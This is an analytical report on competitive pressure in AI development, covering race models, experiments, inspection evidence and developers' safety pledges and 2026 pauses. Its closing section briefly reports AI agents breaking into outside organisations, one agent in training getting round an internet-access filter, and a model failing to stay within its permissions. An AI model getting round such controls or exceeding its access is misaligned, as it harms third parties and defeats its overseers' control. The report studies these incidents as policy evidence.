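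Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In that model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk to everybody, so a developer that is stricter than its loosest rival loses sales without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one with the most to gain from winning. The risk is highest with two competitors, because a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins when there are more.

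That last result requires the prize to be small compared with the loss in a catastrophe. In Polborn's formula, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1) × π / (N × (N + π)),

where N is the number of developers and π is the prize divided by the loss. If the prize is a tenth of the loss, going from two developers to five reduces the pressure by about a third. If the prize is ten times the loss, the same change increases it by 28%. A company with few assets and a chance at an enormous fortune is closer to the second case. For companies that put profit first, then, both models suggest that a few extra competitors make the race more dangerous, although in Polborn's the pressure eases again when there are many.

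### Why a firm may want rules for everyone

In the original payoff table, Alpha and Beta both skip the tests and earn $2 billion each. Suppose a law imposes a $4 billion fine for skipping. A company that skips alone now earns $4 billion instead of $8 billion, and if both skip, each loses $2 billion. Testing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, so both test and pay no fine. Each earns $5 billion, which is $3 billion more than without the law.

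A company can therefore sincerely ask for such a law while continuing to skip the tests until the law passes. Bueno de Mesquita argues that AI executives who call for regulation while investing billions in the technology may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, whether or not the executives are public-spirited. Such a request doesn't prove sincerity, however, since a company hoping to burden smaller rivals might make the same one.

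Acting alone is less reliable. If Alpha irrevocably commits to testing in the original table, Beta skips testing and earns 8. In the assurance game, Beta would respond to the same commitment by testing too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to a slower, safer pace, because its competitors then slow down too. A voluntary commitment may therefore make the race safer or just lose the firm business, and it can help only if rivals believe it.

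### Cheaper computing and subsidies

A government could also influence the race by changing the price of computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. The effect of cheaper computing depends on how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. If a developer doubles the computing power it spends on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

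2^(α − θβ).

α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much each gain in performance reduces safety. With α and β both at 0.5, doubling computing power raises the odds of a safe outcome by 19% if θ is 0.5 but lowers them by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing promotes safety when θ is below α/β and harms it when θ is above that ratio. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still be hard to control in other ways.

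Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire if the subsidy is small. A rival may cut corners to keep up, and the harm from this can outweigh the benefit of the careful developer's extra spending. A very large subsidy works because the other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can concentrate on safety.

Which developer to subsidise also depends on why one is more careful. If it is careful because it believes safety is difficult, subsidising it is the better choice when only the winner can cause a disaster, provided its rival believes safety is very much easier. If it is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidising its rival is often better, because the rival then feels less pressure to race and the careful developer doesn't lower its standards much to catch up. These results come from computer calculations at selected settings, with no companies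 entering or leaving the market, so they are stronger evidence against small subsidies than for choosing a particular recipient.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should intervene in a race. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes and extends its model. In this model, companies either always take precautions or never do, and they tend to copy whichever approach earns more. Those that skip precautions develop AI faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

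Suppose skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that the direct cost of precautions hardly matters. Three ranges of risk follow from the payoffs:

- If the risk of disaster is below 33%, companies skip precautions, and their total profit is higher as a result. A rule that forces them to slow down is "over-regulation" in this model.
- Between 33% and 78%, companies still tend to skip precautions, although they would earn more if all of them took care. Regulation helps here.
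- Above 78%, companies tend to take precautions without being told to.

The lower limit looks high because the calculation counts only the companies' own gains and losses. If a disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth, regulation would be justified once the risk reached about 17%. Greater harm to outsiders would lower the limit further. The model is therefore a poor argument against regulating a dangerous technology, but it does show that regulation can delay useful products when the danger is small. Jensen and colleagues report that, in later work by Han and colleagues, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could both reduce risk, but only the taxes could lead to over-regulation.

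Bova and colleagues add private inspectors, whom a government pays to check on developers. Good inspection is expensive, so the method of payment matters. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a good inspector earns nothing, because companies behave safely when they know the inspector is good. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. This works only if the government can discover what the inspectors missed.

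### Conditions for cooperation

Companies can also try to reach a safer outcome themselves. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete on price and performance. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates with examples from several industries. Each condition corresponds either to a number in the assurance game between Alpha and Beta or to the companies' confidence in each other.

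| Condition | Effect in the assurance game | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will test | Companies reveal what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | Testing together pays more than 5 | Specialists in fraud and risk from different companies meet to exchange methods |
| Low exposure | Testing alone pays more than 1 | Electronics makers that switched to lead-free solder for the EU market had little to fear from one that didn't |
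| Low advantage | Skipping alone pays less than 4 | A non-standard USB connector doesn't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Skipping together pays less than 2 | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear power industry set up a private body to evaluate its plants |

Small changes in the payoffs can greatly reduce how confident Alpha must be that Beta will test before it will test too. Alpha initially has to be more than 50% confident. Raising the 5 to 6, cutting the 4 to 3, raising the 1 to 1.5, or cutting the 2 to 1.5 would each lower that threshold to 33%. In the original prisoner's dilemma, however, Alpha would skip testing even if it were certain that Beta would test, because it would gain an advantage over Beta.

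Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Companies can therefore face pressure to race without neglecting safety, but these restraints have had less time to develop in the AI industry.

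### The prize for being first and the cost of safety

All these models depend on a large reward for being first. A report from RAND, an American research institute, contrasts two views of how long an early lead in AGI would last. In one view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as they did with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI may differ in ways that let the leader stay ahead permanently. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finishing line. Companies in a perpetual race still want to stay ahead, but a company that loses one round can compete in the next.

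If rivals can catch up in a few months, the reward for skipping the tests shrinks. In the payoff table, reducing this reward from 8 to 4 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, just as the loss of customers did. But the companies will race if they believe the prize is large and lasting, even if they are wrong.

Gan divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest depends directly on beating a rival, so the other two would remain even if the prize were small.

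The models also assume that safety practices slow a developer down or weaken its product, but many do neither. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and expects fierce competition to make developers invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it argues that frontier developers neglect the research needed to understand and prevent rare catastrophes. The race models therefore apply much more closely to precautions against catastrophe, such as testing whether an AI system can help someone make biological weapons, than to work on everyday reliability.

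Jensen and colleagues' advice on subsidies can also depend on how much safety conflicts with performance. When the conflict is strong, a close race encourages both developers to cut corners on safety, and a subsidy is better spent on the more productive one. When there is little or no conflict, developers can remain safe even in a close race, and in some versions of the model a subsidy is better spent helping the weaker developer catch up.

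## Experiments on racing, buying and inspection

The race models assume that companies weigh the danger against the prize and choose the most profitable option. Volunteers who raced for money in an experiment published in 2026 did not quite behave that way. Experiments can also test whether buyers would pay for safety and whether inspectors can make firms safer without driving them out of business, but the closest evidence on these two questions concerns privacy and workplace injuries.

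### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while a player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 and left the rival with 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

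Only the winner of a race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The table shows what a player who never changes course can expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

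| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

A player who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival earns only about 5. So at 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the pair is no worse off when both choose it. At 60% and 90%, the game resembles the assurance game between Alpha and Beta.

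Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would choose Safe more often at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although doing so was very expensive at 90%. This result counts against the race models, in which a greater danger to the developer generally makes it more careful.

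The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the difference from the other groups is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and partners' influence on each other. The lower risk may have led this group to choose Unsafe more often, but its makeup was also different. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups.

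### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607), so a player otherwise equally likely to choose either would choose Unsafe 65% of the time. In the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own underlying tendency, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

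The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. Even then, the result was statistically significant only when the regression included the player's first move of the game. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship disappeared or reversed slightly. The game's rules may also have produced some of the effect. A player who was unlikely to win had little to lose from a setback and earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real company in third place can still cause a disaster.

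Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate whichever strategy earns most. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the volunteers' behaviour most closely when imitation was weak and players often switched strategy at random, which suggests that much of what the volunteers did had little to do with strategy.

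If people do copy their rivals, warning developers about the danger may do less to make them careful than assuring them that their competitors are being careful. But the volunteers saw each other's choices after every round. AI companies can see when a rival releases a product but much less about how the rival tested it, so they may assume that a fast release was a careless one and respond accordingly.

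The experiment doesn't answer the main questions about companies. Its players were online volunteers with a bonus of at most £5 at stake, not managers with shareholders, lawyers and a safety team. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test external harm, and people might take more risks, or fewer, when strangers would bear the harm. Every pair competed under the same rules, and no players developed the technology alone for comparison, so the results can't show that competition made anyone less careful. The experiment also didn't assign the rivals' moves at random, so the link between one player's move and the next is a correlation.

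### What buyers would pay for

In the $4 million example, $3 million of extra profit from customers who value safety was enough to change the firm's decision. There is very little evidence that real customers would pay extra for a safer AI product. The closest experiments measured the monetary value that consumers, not business buyers, placed on privacy.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each respondent was shown six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Because price and features varied independently, the choices show how big a price difference would offset each feature.

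| Feature | Worth per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. Customers may therefore be willing to pay to avoid a safety practice, since having staff read suspicious conversations is one way for a developer to catch fraudsters.

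A premium of this kind would also favour large firms. If a million subscribers actually paid $2.97 more a month, the feature would bring in about $36 million a year. At the same premium, a developer with 10,000 subscribers would collect about $360,000 a year, which wouldn't cover a $500,000 audit.

However, nobody in the experiment had to pay, and people say they would spend more when the money is hypothetical. More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever bought a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on what they typed, and they are unlikely to know more about the developer's safety tests.

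Trust doesn't automatically lead to sales either. Among users who ranked both assistants for trustworthiness, 59% put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, but 58% of all users relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7% on Claude. Of the people who had heard of Claude but never used it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it, and Zou can't tell which from a single survey.

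Trust may bring in customers without letting a company raise its price. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents that carry out tasks for their users, found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay for an agent. Among those who would pay, trust did not predict how much. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, so it doesn't show that a careful developer would take customers from a careless one.

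People seem willing to pay for a guarantee. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) bid for a label that ruled out any leak of their data, and the average bid was close to what a leak would have cost them. Those who chose personalised AI bid more than theory predicted. No auditor can guarantee that an AI model will never do harm, and studies disagree on whether weaker labels increase trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another in which they did not. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one study in which seals on shopping websites increased trust and another in which AI certification labels made no difference. The studies cited in these two papers measured trust, which customers can express without spending any money.

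*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a firm can't charge more for safety teams and red-teaming because customers don't know about the work and investors can't judge it. It recommends independent certification. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument agrees with Klein and Leffler's model, in which reputation restrains a firm only if buyers find out what it did. A large business customer can at least demand documents before signing a contract, so it might pay for safety work that consumers never see.

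### Random inspections in California

Where customers don't reward safety, a government can require it and send inspectors. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the agency had not picked, matching them by industry and region and as closely as possible by size. Every firm had a single site and at least ten employees, and the average was 34.

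Inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms, and the cost of their injuries, measured by workers' compensation claims, fell by 26%. The drop in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. In testimony to Congress under the same title as the paper, Levine (2012) also gave these estimates of how inspection affected the firms' growth:

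| | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The figures rule out a large loss of jobs. They don't rule out a fall in sales of several percent.

The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't know exactly which firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick similar firms for comparison. For this reason the US Department of Labor classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence of cause and effect "moderate". It accepted that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

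The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with very high injury rates. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that the trial covered 13,251 workplaces. Those selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The trial found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. The 3% figure underestimates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected and 24% of the others later were. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.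 It also calculates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits would prevent the most.

### From factory inspections to AI

Both groups of Californian firms had to obey the same safety laws, so the 9.4% is the effect of an inspection. This suggests that a mandate without inspection leaves some preventable harm in place. The study could not measure how far the threat of inspection improved safety at other firms. Like the developer that tests alone in the race models, an inspected firm had competitors that were not inspected, but it lost no detectable business to them. These were small companies, so inspection may be affordable for firms much smaller than Google.

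Levine estimates that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. About $33,000 of this is lower compensation payments. The rest is a rough estimate, made by multiplying that sum by what executives told an insurance company about the indirect costs of injuries. If the savings are anywhere near this large, it is odd that the firms waited for an inspector. Insurers may have kept some of the money, and managers may not have noticed the hazards before the inspection. If managers miss hazards, a firm can neglect a practice that would have paid for itself, a mistake that models of perfectly calculating companies leave out. But the researchers didn't measure what firms spent on fixing the hazards, and the sales estimates are too imprecise to rule out an extra $20,000 a year.

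Several features of workplace safety are missing from AI. Injuries are common enough that researchers could detect a fall of 9%, but nobody could detect the same fall in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, while tests for dangerous abilities in a model are still unreliable. Injured workers also have a claim to compensation, which gives their employer a reason to act on an inspector's advice, whereas a stranger harmed by AI may have no practical claim. A workshop can usually go on selling while it fixes a fault, but a developer that has to hold back a model until inspectors approve it may lose the lead it was racing for. The Californian study could not measure the effect of such a delay. The comparison is closest for downstream firms such as the travel agencies, whose chatbots make frequent mistakes that customers complain about.

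A successful inspection regime for AI might look like a failure at first. Levine and his colleagues measured injuries by compensation claims because inspectors often find that a firm's own injury log is incomplete and order the firm to keep better records, which makes it look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, very large factories more than doubled the injury rates they reported after the federal agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. AI has no equivalent of the compensation system, so if inspected developers reported more incidents, outsiders would struggle to tell whether their models had become more harmful or their records more complete.

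## What the largest developers have promised and done

AI developers have mostly had no inspectors, but they have made many public safety promises, some of which outsiders can check. The leading companies have kept a fair number of the cheaper promises and weakened the most expensive one. In the summer of 2026, some of these companies also stopped work at a real cost, usually after something had gone wrong.

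### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let red teams attack their models, to share information about dangers, to reward outsiders who find flaws and to guard the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)

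*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

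The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. The table shows most of the scores by type of company.

| Type of company | Scores |
|---|---|
| Specialised frontier developers | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80% |
| Large, diversified companies | Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% |
| Other large technology companies | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Apple 13% |
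| Smaller developers | Cohere 43%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37% |

Size alone does not predict these scores. OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Google, though both are far smaller. If cost were the main obstacle, Apple and Nvidia would have scored about as well as Google, because they could afford the same teams. But Apple scored less than half as much as Stability AI, a start-up. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which partly excuses its low score. Nvidia and Salesforce, however, had as much time as Cohere and scored only a little higher than Apple.

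Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most capable models, is a better guide to a company's score. The Forum's six members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. More of the commitments apply to companies with frontier models, and governments and journalists watch those companies more closely. The Forum also publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments. The scores can't show which of these factors matters most.

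The companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit the individual scores it reports.) These low scores are surprising, because security is the practice on which a company's interests and the public's agree most closely. The scores are probably low because the researchers counted only published evidence, and a company with good defences has little reason to describe them to thieves. Some companies that scored zero may therefore be keeping this promise without publishing proof.

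The next-lowest score was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because a reward only works if people know about it. The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, overstates what the industry has done, because the half of the companies that made no such models received full credit. The other half averaged 84%.

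Results on some individual questions fit the companies' incentives fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the government access that the public doesn't have, and only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real power.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a promise had changed anything, since the company might have done the same work without it. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

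### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers a wider range of practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence the institute had gathered on 37 indicators by 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
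|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and this affects what its index measures. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised the five companies' grades. The index also rewards disclosure, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It couldn't verify what the companies told it.

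Money again explains only part of the ranking. DeepSeek and Mistral are small beside Google, and neither has published a safety framework, which would fit with the fixed costs of safety work burdening small developers most. But Alibaba, which is very large, hasn't published one either, and Meta scored half as much as Anthropic. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh despite having a wealthy owner. SpaceX, which owns it, raised about $86 billion from a share sale in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

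The reviewers gave their best grades for practices that cost little. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, partly because it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also noted that no company had run trials to measure how much the models in the index help people do serious harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that its staff had already been using the model widely before outsiders finished testing it.

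A third scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only openness, using 100 questions about how developers build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers also changed some questions and added companies, so the fall exaggerates how much any one company's behaviour changed. But a real decline in openness would weaken the effect of reputation.

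### Pledges to stop

Promises to halt development are much harder to keep than promises to publish documents. Anthropic's safety framework used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge because of competition, not because of a new finding that the models were safer. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

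By June the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found similar retreats at three other developers. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backtracked. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

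While dangerous abilities are years away, a developer gives up nothing by promising to stop. As its models approach those abilities, keeping the promise requires a larger sacrifice, and the developer is more tempted to rewrite it. The timing of developers' changes to their promises fits that pattern, which is a reason to discount any unconditional promise about a distant danger.

The race models suggest a kinder reading, since a company that promises to stop alone may only lose business to its rivals. "We will stop if you do" is a sensible offer in an assurance game, but it works only if rivals can tell when the condition has been met. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. All of them wanted companies in several countries to stop together on verifiable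 terms, but they gave rivals nothing definite to accept. According to the Future of Life Institute, they left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide, and none offered to go first.

In the same week that its new framework took effect, Anthropic gave up revenue to keep a different commitment. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Despite competition, the company was still willing to lose money for at least one of its principles. But losing a contract costs a limited sum, while a developer that stops training alone might never catch up.

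### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later in the year, three of the four companies that had weakened their pledges stopped or delayed some work anyway. OpenAI did so several times. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

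In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

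The cost of the two-week pause can be estimated only roughly. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then more than $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. The pause stopped training but not sales, so the company lost only the extra income it would have earned by releasing better models two weeks earlier. If those models raised revenue by 10%, the loss would be about $150 million. It would be larger if OpenAI permanently lost customers to a faster rival.

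OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The stopping condition in version 2 of its framework may have had some effect, but OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already criticised the company for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers.

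A larger pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would suspend nearly all tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the decision to that agent. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) connects it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. OpenAI accepted an open-ended delay, saying it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

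OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on 28 September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The commercial cost was probably higher than that of the August pause, because Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, six days earlier. Of all these decisions, this is the clearest case of a pre-release test changing what a company sold. Safety and quality also largely coincide here, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

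On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The pause probably cost less than OpenAI's, since only part of the training stopped.

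Meta's delay is harder to judge. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had held back its Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. If his account is accurate and Meta acted before anything went wrong, the delay is better evidence of caution than a pause after a break-in.

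In the other pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after their models had harmed other organisations, and in OpenAI's case after the victim had spoken publicly. Exposure meant that the harm also hurt the company, through lost trust and possible lawsuits. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to visible failures, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

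### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce corrections.

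Another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the accord has no formal enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding". The plan for outside auditors improves on the 2023 commitments, which nobody officially checked. Wang and colleagues also recommended precise wording and evidence that the public can verify, but Baker Botts reports doubts about how clear and strict the controls are, and the audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board.

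At a meeting on 3 December described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile begun to keep a separate promise to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside researchers who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei made the promise for Anthropic on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched it.

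Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An auditor that hopes to keep a valuable client has a reason to be lenient, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

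The next arrangement was more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

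Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Independent publication would add most in this area, because these are the dangers customers are least able to notice. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

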